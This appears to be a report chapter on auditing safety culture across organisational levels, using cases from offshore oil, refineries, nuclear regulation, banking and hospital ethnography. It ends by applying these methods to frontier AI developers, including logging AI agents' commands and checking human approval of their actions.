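Staff at Texas City and on the Deepwater Horizon had raised some of the right worries, but a survey on the Norwegian platform Snorre Alpha gave little sign of trouble. In November 2004, gas escaped from a well and rose through the seabed beneath the platform, and a spark could have destroyed it. Most of the more than 200 people aboard left by helicopter while a small crew stayed and got the well under control, and nobody died.

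In *Safety Culture Assessment: A Mission Impossible?*, the safety researcher Stian Antonsen (2009) compared a safety culture survey from before the blowout with two investigations from after it. The survey results were favourable, but the investigators found serious weaknesses. Norway's petroleum safety regulator listed 28 departures from its rules, including failures to follow procedures, assess risks properly and involve management. Antonsen doubts that such surveys can predict which organisations will have major accidents.

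People filling in a questionnaire may describe the attitudes they think a good worker should have. A crew that has come to see a skipped step as normal, much as NASA did with O-ring damage, can also honestly agree that it takes safety seriously. An interviewer who asks the crew to describe its last well operation step by step is more likely to notice the missing step.

However, the survey and the investigation that Antonsen compares differed in both method and timing. The survey used a questionnaire before the blowout, while the investigators used interviews and documents after it, when they knew what had happened. The contrast may therefore owe as much to hindsight as to method. The BP review also suggests this, because its survey and interviews both took place after a disaster, within a few months of each other, and their findings mostly agreed.

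Snorre Alpha is still a good reason to check a clean result against other evidence, for instance by asking an outside specialist to inspect a few safeguards.

### A warning that worked

The Baker Panel's consultants found trouble through such interviews in March 2006 at the Whiting refinery in Indiana. On one tower, relief valves sat behind rupture disks, thin barriers designed to burst when the pressure gets too high. A disk bursts when the pressure on one side is high enough above the pressure on the other. If a pinhole leak lets pressure build up behind the disk, it may not burst until the tower is well past its limit. Operators had recorded the pressure behind the eight disks every quarter, and in every log for two years it was too high at seven of them.

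Asking people at every level whether the disks were safe would probably not have exposed this. From records and interviews, the consultants concluded that operations and maintenance staff did not understand what a pinhole leak could do, even though BP's standards explained it. Staff planned to deal with the disks at some future shutdown. The hazard was visible in the records, and the interviews helped explain why it had lasted for two years.

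The consultants told the refinery's managers immediately. BP quickly corrected the problem, investigated it and alerted its other refineries, and checks at Carson and Toledo found more disks with pressure behind them or no proper monitoring. BP responded far faster than it had to the reviews of Texas City's culture. The consultants had reported a particular piece of equipment, a reading and a known repair, whereas Telos had reported unclear responsibilities and widespread worry, which no one person could fix. An interviewer who hears that maintenance is poor can make the complaint easier to act on by asking which valve the worker means and who has the work order.

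## How do nuclear and bank supervisors assess culture across levels?

The Baker Panel, which BP set up and paid for, could recommend changes at the company's refineries but could not order them. Some regulators also interview staff at every level, and they can insist on access and return to check whether anything has changed. Two of the most developed programmes cover American nuclear plants and Dutch banks.

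### When an American nuclear plant gets into trouble

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grades problems at nuclear plants by colour, from green (the least serious) through white and yellow to red. One red problem or several yellow ones can put a plant in the fourth column of a table called the action matrix. The NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 4 (Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone) Inputs* (2022) sets out the inspection that follows, which ranges from emergency pumps to cybersecurity and includes an assessment of safety culture.

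The NRC expects the plant to hire an outside team to assess its culture before the agency does its own assessment. The agency's assessors like to look over the team's methods before it starts. They stay out of its interviews and focus groups, because their presence might change what people say, but they can read the notes afterwards.

They then check whether the team covered every department, the contractors, and every level of management up to corporate headquarters. The NRC looks for responses from about 80% of people if the team handed out a survey in person to the whole site, and 60% to 70% if the survey was done by post or online. A survey that left out the night shift is unlikely to be valid, however many other people filled it in.

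How much the NRC does next depends on what it thinks of the outside team's assessment. If the team did well, the agency concentrates on how the plant responded to the results. If the team skipped senior managers, the agency looks into them itself. If it has little confidence in the results, it can run a full assessment of its own. It allows 120 to 160 hours for checking the plant's assessment and 80 to 360 for its own. Together, these take up at most about a sixth of the roughly 3,000 hours for the whole inspection.

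### Whom the NRC interviews

For a full assessment, the NRC plans to interview about 20% of the workers and supervisors in the groups closest to the plant's failures and about 10% of those in the other main groups, picked at random from staff lists. It also interviews every department head and all the managers above them.

At a plant with 600 workers and supervisors, 100 of them in the groups closest to the failure, this means about 70 interviews plus the managers. That is enough to hear about any common habit, but it can miss things that only a few people know. If only two people in a group of 100 know about a dangerous shortcut, a random 20% sample will miss both of them about 64% of the time. The NRC partly makes up for this by inviting anyone at the site to contact the team and by reading the complaints it received over the past year about the plant's culture.

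Assessors ask workers and managers some of the same questions, including "Are you willing to raise a safety concern?" Both groups must also say, without prompting, where they would take one. Workers then describe what happened when they used each channel, while managers explain how they encourage people to come forward and what an employee can do if the response is unsatisfactory. If managers describe an appeals process that no worker has heard of, the assessors have found a gap in workers' knowledge.

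Focus groups last 90 to 120 minutes. The assessors check that the participants are the people they chose, and they ask any supervisor who has joined a group of workers to leave. They interview people individually when the topic is sensitive, or when colleagues are in conflict or worried about confidentiality.

The assessors also watch people work, using checklists of no more than 15 items. One item is whether anyone challenged the assumptions of the person leading an activity. Another is who brought up nuclear safety, with boxes for each level from corporate management to contractors. If observation is the main source of evidence about an aspect of culture, the assessors plan at least 25 observations in a week. They also read minutes, bonus rules and redacted performance reviews, partly to see how the plant balances safety against production when it evaluates its staff.

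The NRC doesn't run surveys itself, so the only survey in the process is the plant's.

### Turning answers into findings

The NRC breaks safety culture into traits, such as a questioning attitude or an environment where people raise concerns. At least two assessors must examine each trait independently, using at least two methods. The agency calls a conclusion valid if different methods support it and reliable if different assessors reach it separately. It doesn't count one person's account unless another source backs it up.

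Three patterns worry the NRC most:

- Senior managers behave in ways that clearly conflict with what the agency expects.
- One critical department, such as operations or maintenance, is weak on several traits.
- Most departments are weak on several traits.

A gap between levels isn't on this list, although the assessors record which levels and departments show each weakness. Under the procedure, assessors look mainly for consistency, and the lead assessor is supposed to gather more evidence when results conflict. That is sensible if one of the results is a mistake. But if managers and mechanics see the plant differently, more interviews won't resolve the conflict, and an assessor who keeps looking for a single answer could average out that difference, the most useful finding in the notes.

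### Describing before judging

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), through which governments cooperate on nuclear energy, is stricter about keeping description apart from judgement. IAEA's *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016) is a guide for organisations that assess themselves, using documents, questionnaires, interviews, focus groups and observation. The analysis goes in this order:

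1. Each reviewer goes through the material from one method, such as the interviews, and writes down themes without consulting the others.
2. The team compares these themes and agrees on what that method shows.
3. The team combines the results from all five methods into a description of the culture, including any differences between levels.
4. The team finalises this description in writing.
5. Only then does it compare the description with the IAEA's standard for a good safety culture and decide what is strong or weak.

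The guide gives an example of themes from three focus groups. In one, people from different levels were stiff with each other, while new employees got on warmly. In another, planners and maintenance supervisors were at odds. In the third, people competed for the plant manager's attention and younger staff hardly spoke. The combined description mentions clear subcultures, poor coordination between departments and little mentoring. (The stiffness between levels, which a cross-level auditor would want to pursue, has already dropped out of the summary.)

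At the invented AI developer, a description might be that managers think engineers hear about the test before they get a new model, while most engineers hear about it afterwards. The judgement would be that the company breaks its own rule. A team that starts from the rule will tend to sort every remark into "complies" or "doesn't comply", and may never ask why nobody thought it odd to get the model first. Description and judgement can't be fully separated, since someone has to decide which remarks are worth describing, but writing the description down first at least makes it harder to adjust later to fit the judgement.

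The two agencies also disagree about counting. The NRC suggests comparing how often managers mention deadlines with how often they mention nuclear safety. The IAEA warns against turning interviews and observations into numbers because too much would be lost. Counting seems better for behaviour that comes up many times a week, and somebody else can check an auditor's counts. Counting would be a poor way to handle one engineer's long explanation of why he stopped reporting problems.

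For outside assessments, the IAEA sends a team of at least two culture experts for two or three weeks, according to its *ISCA review mission*. The team comes only if the organisation running the nuclear facility asks for it, and usually returns after 18 to 24 months.

### Arkansas and Pilgrim

In March 2013 a heavy generator part fell from a temporary hoist at Arkansas Nuclear One, a plant run by Entergy. Inspectors later found faulty flood barriers, and the two yellow findings put the plant in the fourth column. The NRC sent 28 inspectors there twice in early 2016, according to Talk Business & Politics' *Feds say Entergy's Arkansas nuclear reactors need more oversight* (2016).

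By the time of the inspection, the plant had analysed its failures, commissioned an outside culture assessment and written a recovery plan. NRC's *Arkansas Nuclear One* (2016) concludes that the plant was operating safely and that Entergy understood how its performance had declined. But the plant had not investigated the causes of its culture problems or recognised that following procedures and training staff were problem areas. Anyone who relied on the plant's own account would have missed these gaps. The inspectors had read records and watched work as well as interviewing people, so the findings didn't come from interviews alone. Entergy did further analysis and added corrective actions before the inspection ended.

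At Pilgrim, another Entergy plant, NRC inspectors made their fourth visit in September 2018 to check on 156 corrective actions Entergy had committed to. The NRC's *Pilgrim Nuclear Power Station* (2018) reports interviews and focus groups with 72 staff, supervisors and managers, about 14% of the workforce. Elsewhere it counts 72 individual interviews, eight focus groups and follow-up discussions with 117 people, so the true number is unclear. Most staff thought management put enough emphasis on safety, and they said they could raise concerns without fear of retaliation. The inspectors saw a "marked improvement" since interviews in February 2017.

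Asking again after 19 months is a strength, and few of the reviews done at companies before accidents did anything like it. But the evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the NRC gave no figures by level, and managers may have been more positive than mechanics. Staff also knew that the inspectors were helping to decide whether the plant could leave the fourth column, and many of them presumably wanted it to.

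It is much less clear whether these assessments make plants safer. An NRC team reviewed the agency's safety culture programme using case studies and correlations between culture indicators and plant performance. It recommended allowing independent culture evaluations at plants in the second column, where problems are milder, if circumstances warrant, which suggests the reviewers thought the method useful enough to use earlier. However, correlations can't show that the assessments prevented any problems, and the agency was reviewing its own programme. There seems to be no study comparing plants that had these assessments with similar plants that did not.

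### Psychologists at the Dutch central bank

De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, began supervising culture in response to the 2008 financial crisis. Its book on the method, *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*, explains that the crisis showed "supervision on figures and facts no longer sufficed". A bank can report healthy figures while its directors are making decisions that will ruin it. The central bank set up a specialist unit in November 2010 and began examining banks, insurers and pension funds the following year.

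Most examinations of banks start with a specific concern, according to De Nederlandsche Bank's *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023). The team, which includes psychologists, first reads the bank's files. It surveys staff and interviews people of different ranks, then sits in on board meetings to watch how directors behave with each other. Minutes might record that the board discussed and approved a takeover, while an observer might notice that the chief executive spoke for forty minutes and that the two directors who had privately told interviewers about their doubts said nothing.

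The central bank's findings mostly concern people at the top, and it relies on lower-level staff mainly for evidence of how their leaders behave. The NRC, by contrast, looks for weaknesses in every department.

In a summary of its examinations of 19 banks since 2015, De Nederlandsche Bank (2023) reported that much had improved but that board members would be more effective if they spent more time on reflection. A bank's accounts wouldn't show this, and its minutes probably wouldn't either, because they record what a board decided rather than what it failed to reflect on. However, the finding describes a pattern across many banks, and outsiders can't check it against the evidence from any one of them.

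The unit is small. Its 13 experts had carried out around 100 assessments in the eight years to about 2018, or roughly one per expert each year, according to FINSIA, an Australian finance professionals' association. Most of these assessments found behaviour that could create risks, which is partly to be expected because the central bank mostly examines banks it already has concerns about.

Wijnand Nuijts, the head of the unit, told FINSIA that the method was no panacea. The central bank says that much has improved, but this is its own judgement of banks it supervises. Nobody seems to have tested whether banks lose less money or break fewer rules after an examination than similar banks that weren't examined.

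### Complacency at Commonwealth Bank

Australia instead held a single large inquiry. In August 2017 the country's financial crime agency sued Commonwealth Bank, the largest Australian bank, over tens of thousands of alleged breaches of money laundering law. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, appointed three outsiders to examine the bank's governance, culture and accountability. They read internal papers and interviewed people at the bank, and APRA published their report in May 2018.

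The panel's main conclusion was that years of financial success had "dulled the senses" of the bank. Its leaders had become complacent and were slow to deal with risks that didn't threaten profits. Anyone who looked only at the accounts would have been reassured by the same success that had made the leaders complacent. The bank's internal papers were more informative, since its own auditors had already raised some of the problems. But it was hard to tell from the papers why capable people had read those warnings and not acted quickly.

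APRA made the bank hold an extra A$1 billion of capital until it had fixed its problems. APRA halved this requirement in 2020 and removed the rest in 2022. That means APRA was satisfied with the fixes, but it doesn't prove that the inquiry prevented another scandal.

APRA also required other financial institutions to assess themselves. GRIP's *How bank supervisors can better address behavior and culture* classes this as off-site supervision, unlike the Dutch approach of sending people into the bank. Self-assessment is far cheaper and can cover a whole industry at once. But it is weakest at detecting complacency, the fault the panel found at Commonwealth Bank, because a complacent board is unlikely to notice its own complacency.

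### Are culture findings too subjective to enforce?

Banks and nuclear plants can reasonably object to having to pay for changes just because an assessor disliked the tone of a meeting. Some supervisors share this worry. In a discussion summarised by Starling Insights, bank supervisors recognised that culture is hard to assess because it has no agreed definition. Some observed that supervisors who equate culture with values may end up making moral judgements. Others wanted to look only at "risk culture", the part that directly affects how a bank handles risk and compliance.

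Steven Maijoor, who chairs supervision at the Dutch central bank, is wary of focusing too much on culture. In Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision*, he says, "Ultimately, this is about behaviors, and governance affects behaviors." Two observers can disagree about whether a board has a healthy culture and still agree that nobody questioned the chief executive in three meetings. Focusing on behavior works well for things people do in front of an observer, but less well for complacency, which the observer has to infer.

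The NRC trains and certifies its assessors to make their judgements more consistent. It also requires two assessors and two methods, which protects a plant from one inspector's bad impression. These safeguards would be more convincing if the agency sometimes had two full teams assess the same plant separately and published how often they agreed.

The agency also avoids enforcing culture directly. Its 2011 policy statement on safety culture is "not a regulation or rule", as quoted in Aubrey Daniels International's *Nuclear Safety Culture Assessment*. Inspectors instead treat weak culture as a possible cause of failures that they can establish in other ways. Such failures, like a missing flood barrier, are harder for a plant to dispute than an inspector's opinion of its questioning attitude. At Arkansas, inspectors documented 16 findings of very low safety significance, 11 of which involved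 violations of NRC requirements.

Culture findings can still have consequences. The NRC had kept open Entergy's plan for improving how the Pilgrim plant fixes problems, and closed it in 2018 partly because of what staff said in the interviews and focus groups. So opinions about culture affected when the NRC judged that the plant had done enough, even though nobody could fine the plant for having the wrong culture. This seems a reasonable compromise, as long as the plant can see the NRC's reasons and respond to them.

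### Powers that a hired auditor lacks

A nuclear plant's operator can't easily turn the NRC away, because it needs the agency's licence to run the plant. The NRC chooses whom to interview and which documents to request. A hired auditor has only the access her contract allows, and a company that dislikes her questions can choose not to hire her again.

Supervisors' power to return and check on corrections may matter even more. The NRC's *Independent Safety Culture Assessment Followup* (2025) has inspectors check whether a plant recognises the culture weaknesses behind its serious problems and whether its corrections are good enough. At Texas City, BP received many warnings about its culture, but the people who gave them couldn't keep the refinery under special scrutiny until it acted.

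People may be more careful around an official interviewer who can punish their employer. The NRC tells focus groups that it will not attribute remarks to individuals "to the extent possible", and that it will destroy its records of who took part. It also warns them that the details of an unusual event could identify whoever described it. If someone mentions wrongdoing, the agency has to treat it as a formal allegation, even if the speaker didn't want to make one. An engineer who only wants to explain why a shortcut exists might prefer to talk to a private auditor with no such duty.

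A hired auditor can still get some of this by contract. Before she starts, she can ask for the full staff list, the right to choose interviewees from it, and payment in advance for a second round of interviews a year later. If the company refuses, she can say so in her report.

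## What does watching people work add to interviewing them?

NRC assessors watch people at work as well as interviewing them, but they visit briefly and use short checklists. Ethnographers usually spend much longer with the group they study, watching what its members do and talking to them about it as they do it. Cupit, Mackintosh and Armstrong note in *Using ethnography to study improving healthcare* that no single definition of ethnography is widely accepted. At the invented AI developer, an ethnographer might sit with the engineers for two months. If one of them opened a new model on the day it appeared, she could ask him right then whether anyone had tested it.

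### What people can't tell an interviewer

In an interview, people can report only what they have noticed and remembered. An engineer who has clicked past the same warning every morning for two years probably no longer notices it, so he won't mention it even if he answers frankly.

People also give sincere accounts of their work that don't match what they do. In *Talk Is Cheap*, Jerolmack and Khan use the term "attitudinal fallacy" for the mistake of inferring how people behave in a situation from what they say about it. They argue that many researchers who rely on interviews and surveys routinely make this mistake.

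Even an accurate answer can mislead. *Direct observation methods* describes a study in which researchers asked children with asthma about their exposure to smoking. The children didn't report any smoking in the home, but videos they recorded showed people smoking outside it. Similarly, engineers could truthfully tell an auditor that nobody uses untested models in the company's products, even though they use them every day to write code.

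Other sociologists defended interviews, arguing that talk is a kind of action and that people's stories are crucial to understanding how they see themselves and their world (summarised in Tavory 2020, *Interviews and Inference*). This matters for a cross-level audit because what a chief executive tells her board about testing affects what the board does, whether or not it is true. Observation helps most with gaps in practice, where interviews are weakest.

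### Counting infections in intensive care

From 2009 to 2011, more than 200 English intensive care units took part in Matching Michigan, a programme to reduce bloodstream infections from central lines, tubes that run into a large vein. Each unit reported its infections every month, using the same written definitions. By the end, adult units were reporting 1.48 infections per 1,000 days that patients spent with a line, close to the 1.4 that an earlier project in Michigan had reached.

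Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2012) spent about 855 hours observing 17 of these units. They also interviewed 93 people there and another 29 by telephone. They found that the units were not counting the same things, so nobody could safely compare their rates. Dixon-Woods (2013), in *What counts?*, explains several reasons:

- Under the looser of two definitions, one positive sample was enough if a doctor judged that the infection came from the line. Most reported infections relied on this definition, but doctors varied in how many samples they sent to the laboratory.
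- The stricter definition required matching samples from the line and from elsewhere in the body. Many laboratories weren't equipped for this.
- Some units left out patients at low risk, such as those who had a line for only a few hours after heart surgery. Others left out unusual patients, such as those with several lines after complex surgery.

These choices can greatly change the reported rate. Suppose two units each have 4 infections in 2,000 patient days, a true rate of 2 per 1,000. The first leaves out 500 days from low-risk patients who had no infections, and reports 2.7. The second leaves out 200 days from complicated patients who had 2 of the infections, and reports 1.1. The first unit looks more than twice as dangerous as the second.

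Hardly anyone was cheating, and Dixon-Woods and her colleagues describe the variation as "largely artless rather than artful". Sixteen of the 17 units reported rates for at least part of the programme, so someone reviewing the documents would have found figures that looked complete and a definition that everyone shared.

Interviews at any one unit might not have exposed the problem either. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) reports that most staff thought their own unit's practices were normal. The observers could tell otherwise because they had seen the other units. They also saw when staff filled in the checklist for inserting lines. A form completed after the procedure can look exactly like one completed during it. Only eight of the 17 units recognised that staff were supposed to use the checklist during the procedure, and only two consistently used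 it that way.

The study combined observation with interviews, so it does not show that observation works better than interviewing. The observers mostly saw very good hygiene, but one of the study's most worrying details came from an interview, in which a junior doctor described inserting lines wearing only gloves because a senior doctor insisted on doing it that way.

The fieldwork was also better suited to comparing units than levels of the hierarchy. *A qualitative study of speaking out about patient safety concerns*, which draws on the same visits, reports that all 98 people interviewed face to face were "shop floor" staff. Of these, 34 were senior doctors and only 8 were staff nurses. The total is five higher than in the 2012 paper because it includes two units outside the programme.

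### Leaders who look for problems

Bad counts could also falsely reassure staff. In some intensive care units, staff took a low infection rate as proof that nothing needed to change, although they hadn't collected the data carefully enough to know. In others, staff dismissed a high rate as bad data.

Dixon-Woods, Baker and colleagues (2013) found similar habits among hospital leaders in a larger study, *Culture and behaviour in the English National Health Service*, which combined seven smaller studies from 2010 to 2012. These smaller studies included over 650 hours of observation, 197 interviews with people from board members to frontline clinicians, and another 107 with senior figures across the health service and beyond. The researchers also used surveys of staff and patients, and the minutes of 793 board meetings.

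They distinguish "problem-sensing" leaders, who go looking for weaknesses, from "comfort-seeking" leaders, who want to hear that all is well. Problem-sensing leaders listen to patients and staff, visit wards unannounced, and shadow employees or briefly swap jobs with them. Comfort-seeking leaders rely on a narrow range of data, worry about how the hospital looks to outsiders, and may dismiss critical staff as "whining". Some staff thought the main purpose of collecting so much data was to have someone to blame.

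Executives and frontline staff often disagreed about why care went wrong. Frontline staff pointed to understaffing, unreliable systems and poor leadership. Some senior managers, especially those who sought reassurance, blamed the behaviour and culture of frontline staff. Senior managers also sometimes couldn't say which clinical teams they had or who led them.

The article includes very little raw data to support these conclusions, and the researchers combined the seven studies through discussion rather than a formal procedure. They found lower death rates in hospitals where staff felt supported by their managers, but they didn't test whether patients did better under leaders who looked for problems.

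The distinction is still useful to an auditor because it can be observed. Almost any executive will say in an interview that they welcome bad news. An observer who attends the executive's weekly meeting for two months can record what happens when someone brings bad news, including whether the executive asks a follow-up question and whether that person brings bad news again.

### Turning observation into an audit

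*Explaining Matching Michigan* states that the study "was not an audit". The researchers didn't score practices with a structured tool, so they couldn't say exactly how often staff complied with the programme's standards.

Before she arrives, an auditor should settle on a standard, such as the rule that staff may not use a new model before its test is finished. She should still write down what she sees before deciding whether it meets the standard, for the reasons the IAEA gives.

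She also has to keep a record that lets someone else trace each finding to its source. Her notes should give the date and place, and separate what she saw from what she concluded. In the intensive care study, one researcher sorted the notes and interviews into themes, two others checked his interpretation, and the team looked for cases that contradicted its ideas.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for audits of American public companies, has rules about how far auditors can trust interviews and observation. Under its standard *AS 1105*, asking staff is never enough by itself to show that a control works. Evidence that an auditor obtains directly is generally more reliable than indirect evidence, but watching a procedure shows only how people carried it out at that moment, and being watched may have changed how they did it.

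The people an auditor observes should be able to reply before she finishes her report. The PCAOB, which inspects audit firms, describes how it handles a possible fault in its *2026 inspections procedures*. Inspectors discuss the possible fault with the firm and may look at more documents. If they still think there is a fault, they describe it on a form, and the firm can answer in writing before the PCAOB decides what to publish. An auditor of an AI developer should give engineers as well as executives a chance to reply, since the engineers may know a good reason for a shortcut when the executives don't. The company should be able to correct facts and have its disagreement printed, but not remove a finding it dislikes.

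### Shorter forms of observation

One person working full time would need about five months to observe for 855 hours. The NRC allows at most 360 hours even for one of its own full culture assessments. Few companies will pay a hired auditor for much more than that, so she will usually have to choose a small part of the company's work and watch it closely.

The auditor could follow one task from start to finish, as financial auditors do with a transaction in a procedure called a walkthrough. UWorld's *Which of the following most accurately describes the process of a walkthrough?* explains that during a walkthrough they may also watch people work, ask them questions and repeat a check themselves. At the invented developer, the auditor could sit each day with whoever was handling a new model. If she was there when the model appeared in the internal tools, she would see the default setting for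 herself.

Another option is to sit in on a decision meeting, as the Dutch central bank's psychologists do. The auditor would read the papers beforehand and note during the meeting which risks nobody raised. Afterwards, before anyone has written the minutes, she could ask three participants separately what the meeting had decided. She might find that the research director thinks the launch depends on a test and the product manager thinks it doesn't.

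Health researchers have observed staff for different lengths of time. Four observers spent a total of 130 hours in an emergency department over eight weeks for *Designing in situ simulation in the emergency department*, and came to focus on how staff handed over patients. *User experience design methodologies for developing a tele-round platform* relied on two five-hour visits to intensive care units in Brazil. That may be enough time to learn how a ward round works, but it gives staff little time to get used to a stranger.

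*Quick and dirty?* (Vindrola-Padros and Vindrola-Padros, 2017) reviewed 26 articles on rapid ethnographies in health care and concluded that such studies can produce useful findings in time for people to act on them. But the articles often explained their analysis poorly and said too little about how the researchers might have affected the results. *Rapid ethnographies in the NHS* (2022) reports an older criticism, that rapid studies relied too heavily on structured guides and left little room for lucky discoveries. The default setting is one such discovery, since nobody would have thought to put it in a guide.

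An auditor is also unlikely to see rare events on a short visit. If the developer skips a required test for 1 model in 20, an auditor who follows five models has a 23% chance of seeing it happen. She would need to follow 59 for a 95% chance. Records are better for finding out how often tests are skipped, though observation is better for learning how it happens.

### When people know someone is watching

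People often behave better in front of an observer, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. Wu, Lee and colleagues measured it at a hospital in Taiwan in *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* (2018). Some observers watched openly, while others, mostly medical students, watched secretly, memorised what they saw and wrote it down later. The researchers matched 3,047 pairs of observations by occupation, department, place and time.

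| | Watched openly | Watched secretly |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | 78% | 55% |
| Nurses | 84% | 54% |
| Physicians | 68% | 57% |

The figures are the share of occasions on which people cleaned their hands when they should have. An open observer would have concluded that nurses were much more careful than physicians, but the secret observers found them slightly less careful. Differences between the two sets of observers could explain some of the discrepancy, although they had nearly the same training. In a cross-level audit, if engineers react to being watched more than managers do, the observer could report a gap between the levels that doesn't exist or miss one that does.

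The usual reply is that being watched changes people's behaviour less over time. Choi, Jung and Grantcharov (2019), in *Impact of hawthorne effect*, found only three studies of health workers that kept observing them over time, and the effect shrank in two. *Validation of the Work Observation Method By Activity Timing (WOMBAT) method* checked whether critical care staff socialised less in the first minutes of an observation, when they would presumably be most self-conscious, and found no significant difference. The paper acknowledges that this test would miss people who stayed on their best behaviour throughout.

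*Observe Before You Leap* adds that interviews and surveys have the same problem, because people may give the answers they think the interviewer wants. Giving a good answer for an hour is probably easier than changing how a whole team works for two months. The engineers could wait for the test while the auditor was in the room, but the tools team would have to remember to switch off the default setting. If people follow a rule only when watched, they evidently know it, so more training is unlikely to help.

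Secret observation would avoid the effect, but it would be a poor choice inside a company because employees who discovered it would have good reason never to speak frankly to an auditor again.

### Checking the observer

Readers of an ethnography often have to take the researcher's word for what happened, especially if she has promised to hide the names of people and places. The 2017 book *Interrogating Ethnography* criticised some common practices in the field and suggested ways to make them more rigorous, according to its author's 2021 Social Science Space article, *Parsing fact and perception in ethnography*.

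An auditor can reduce this problem by sending two people to the same meeting and having each write notes before they discuss it. This differs from sending more people to more places, as in *How do frontline staff use patient experience data for service improvement?*, where three ethnographers worked across six hospital sites. None of them knew all the sites in detail, so they had to plan regular discussions to reconcile their interpretations. The auditor should also check whatever she can against records.

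Observers may also come to share their hosts' view. After two months with friendly engineers, the auditor might see access being on by default as normal, just as they do. To some extent this is useful, because Vaughan could explain NASA's decisions only by understanding why they had seemed reasonable to the people making them. But the auditor still has to judge the practice. She can list everything that seems odd to her in her first week and reread the list at the end. A colleague who never visits the company can read her notes every week and ask why she has stopped mentioning something.

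### Work on screens and by AI agents

An auditor walking through an AI developer's office would mostly see people typing. To observe their work, she would have to sit beside an engineer or watch his shared screen, and ask him to explain what he is doing. She could then see which alerts he closes without reading. If a safety test fails, she could see whether he investigates, reruns it or changes the passing score, and whom he messages before he decides.

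Much of the discussion happens in chat channels. An auditor can look at who asks for an exception, who answers, and whether the conversation stops at an interesting point because the participants have moved to private messages. Seeing her name in the list of members may encourage them to move, so it would help to read the channel's history from before she arrived, provided that staff know about this and the agreement with the company sets limits on her access to private messages.

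Logs can replace much of the watching. They can show who opened a model, when the test began and how many times someone reran it, and they can cover all 59 models instead of five. If the logs were recorded before anyone planned an audit, nobody had changed their behavior for the auditor, though staff may have known that the company was monitoring them. *Observe Before You Leap* describes a low-tech equivalent, in which researchers hid a motion sensor in a bar of soap and found that people washed their hands 35% more when an observer was present.

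But a sensor doesn't record why somebody didn't wash, and a log has the same limitation. It might show that an engineer ran a test three times until the model passed. An auditor sitting beside him might hear that the test always fails the first time because a server is slow to start. She could then check the server, and she might also learn that everyone on the team believes this explanation but nobody has checked it.

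A developer can keep a much richer record of an AI agent's work than would be possible for a human employee's, because the developer can store every command the agent runs and every message it sends. The auditor can then reconstruct the work in detail without having been there, although she will need software to search so much material and should read a random sample herself. She shouldn't rely on an agent's own explanation of what it did, any more than on an engineer's, because the commands the agent ran are better evidence.

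Auditors still have a reason to watch the people who supervise the agents. Suppose the chief executive says a human reviews every risky action, and the log shows that one engineer approved 40 requests in an hour, typically within six seconds. He may be approving them without reading them, or he may have read the agent's whole plan that morning and be checking only for departures from it. An auditor who sits with him for an hour can see what he reads, then ask the chief executive how long she thinks each review takes.

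## What have interviews and surveys inside AI developers shown so far?

Nobody seems to have published a study that put matched questions to executives, managers and frontline staff at a frontier AI developer. Academics have interviewed many AI staff across technology companies, and a few developers have surveyed their own employees, mostly about other subjects. Disputes at OpenAI have also revealed what its board and staff each knew about the same events.

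### Staff who work on responsible AI

Most of the academic interviews are with people who work on "responsible AI", the industry's name for efforts to make AI systems fair, transparent and safe. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 of them at 19 organisations in late 2019. Fourteen did this work individually rather than in a team, and 11 volunteered time outside their official jobs. Most described employers that acted only under outside pressure, such as bad press. Some got colleagues' attention by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news outlet, found out.

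The 26 interviewees included engineers, lawyers, product managers and policy staff. But they came from 19 organisations, an average of fewer than two per organisation, so the researchers couldn't compare one company's executives with its engineers.

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) looked specifically for decoupling between companies' policies, practices and outcomes. They found it in interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. The ethics staff mostly found engineers and product managers friendly and willing to help. Their recommendations still lost out, because companies put launches first and the benefits of ethics work were hard to express in the metrics that companies reward. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on. If an auditor had asked those engineers whether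 they supported ethics work, they would probably have said yes and meant it, even though the recommendations were losing out.

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews. Many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the study probably under-represents the most secretive companies.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 of these studies, published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, many developers did not see fairness or transparency as relevant to their work. In later ones most did, and companies had created specialist jobs and routine tests. Better evidence of change comes from a researcher who interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, instead of comparing different groups. The interviewees also thought the industry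 had come to treat AI ethics as more important.

More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Staff often met resistance from leaders when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Some companies now count good documentation towards employees' performance targets, but practitioners worry that documentation is becoming a box-ticking exercise. If both are true, a company could do better in document reviews each year without its work getting any safer.

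These complaints come largely from people who work on responsible AI, and most departments think they deserve more staff and money. The studies' methods do little to correct for this possible bias. Of the 161 papers, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, but only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people as they work.

Two recent studies suggest that leaders and colleagues can be distant from decisions made in the company's name. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, a 2025 interview study of 26 practitioners, found that only four mentioned supervisors, project managers or government authorities guiding or approving decisions about fairness, while nine mentioned technical and subject experts. But engineers may not know what their managers approved, so managers need to be interviewed too. At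 a start-up described in *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), AI governance had consisted mainly of what one officer knew and documents that colleagues rarely used. A workshop led colleagues to share the officer's concern for governance, though the officer kept the final responsibility.

### Templates that staff filled in afterwards

Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, come closer to a cross-level audit, because they studied both the people who wrote the rules and the people who had to follow them at the same organisation. In 2023 they sat in on three meetings of its governance team, eight project meetings and four working sessions between a governance specialist and a data scientist. They also held five semi-structured interviews, two with the governance team and three with data scientists.

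The governance team had written templates, workflows and training modules with step-by-step instructions, but the data scientists mostly ignored them. One data scientist skipped the sections on fairness and validation and completed only the part that helped with her immediate task. Responsible AI came up once in the project meetings, in passing. One team filled in its templates after finishing the work, purely to show clients that it had complied.

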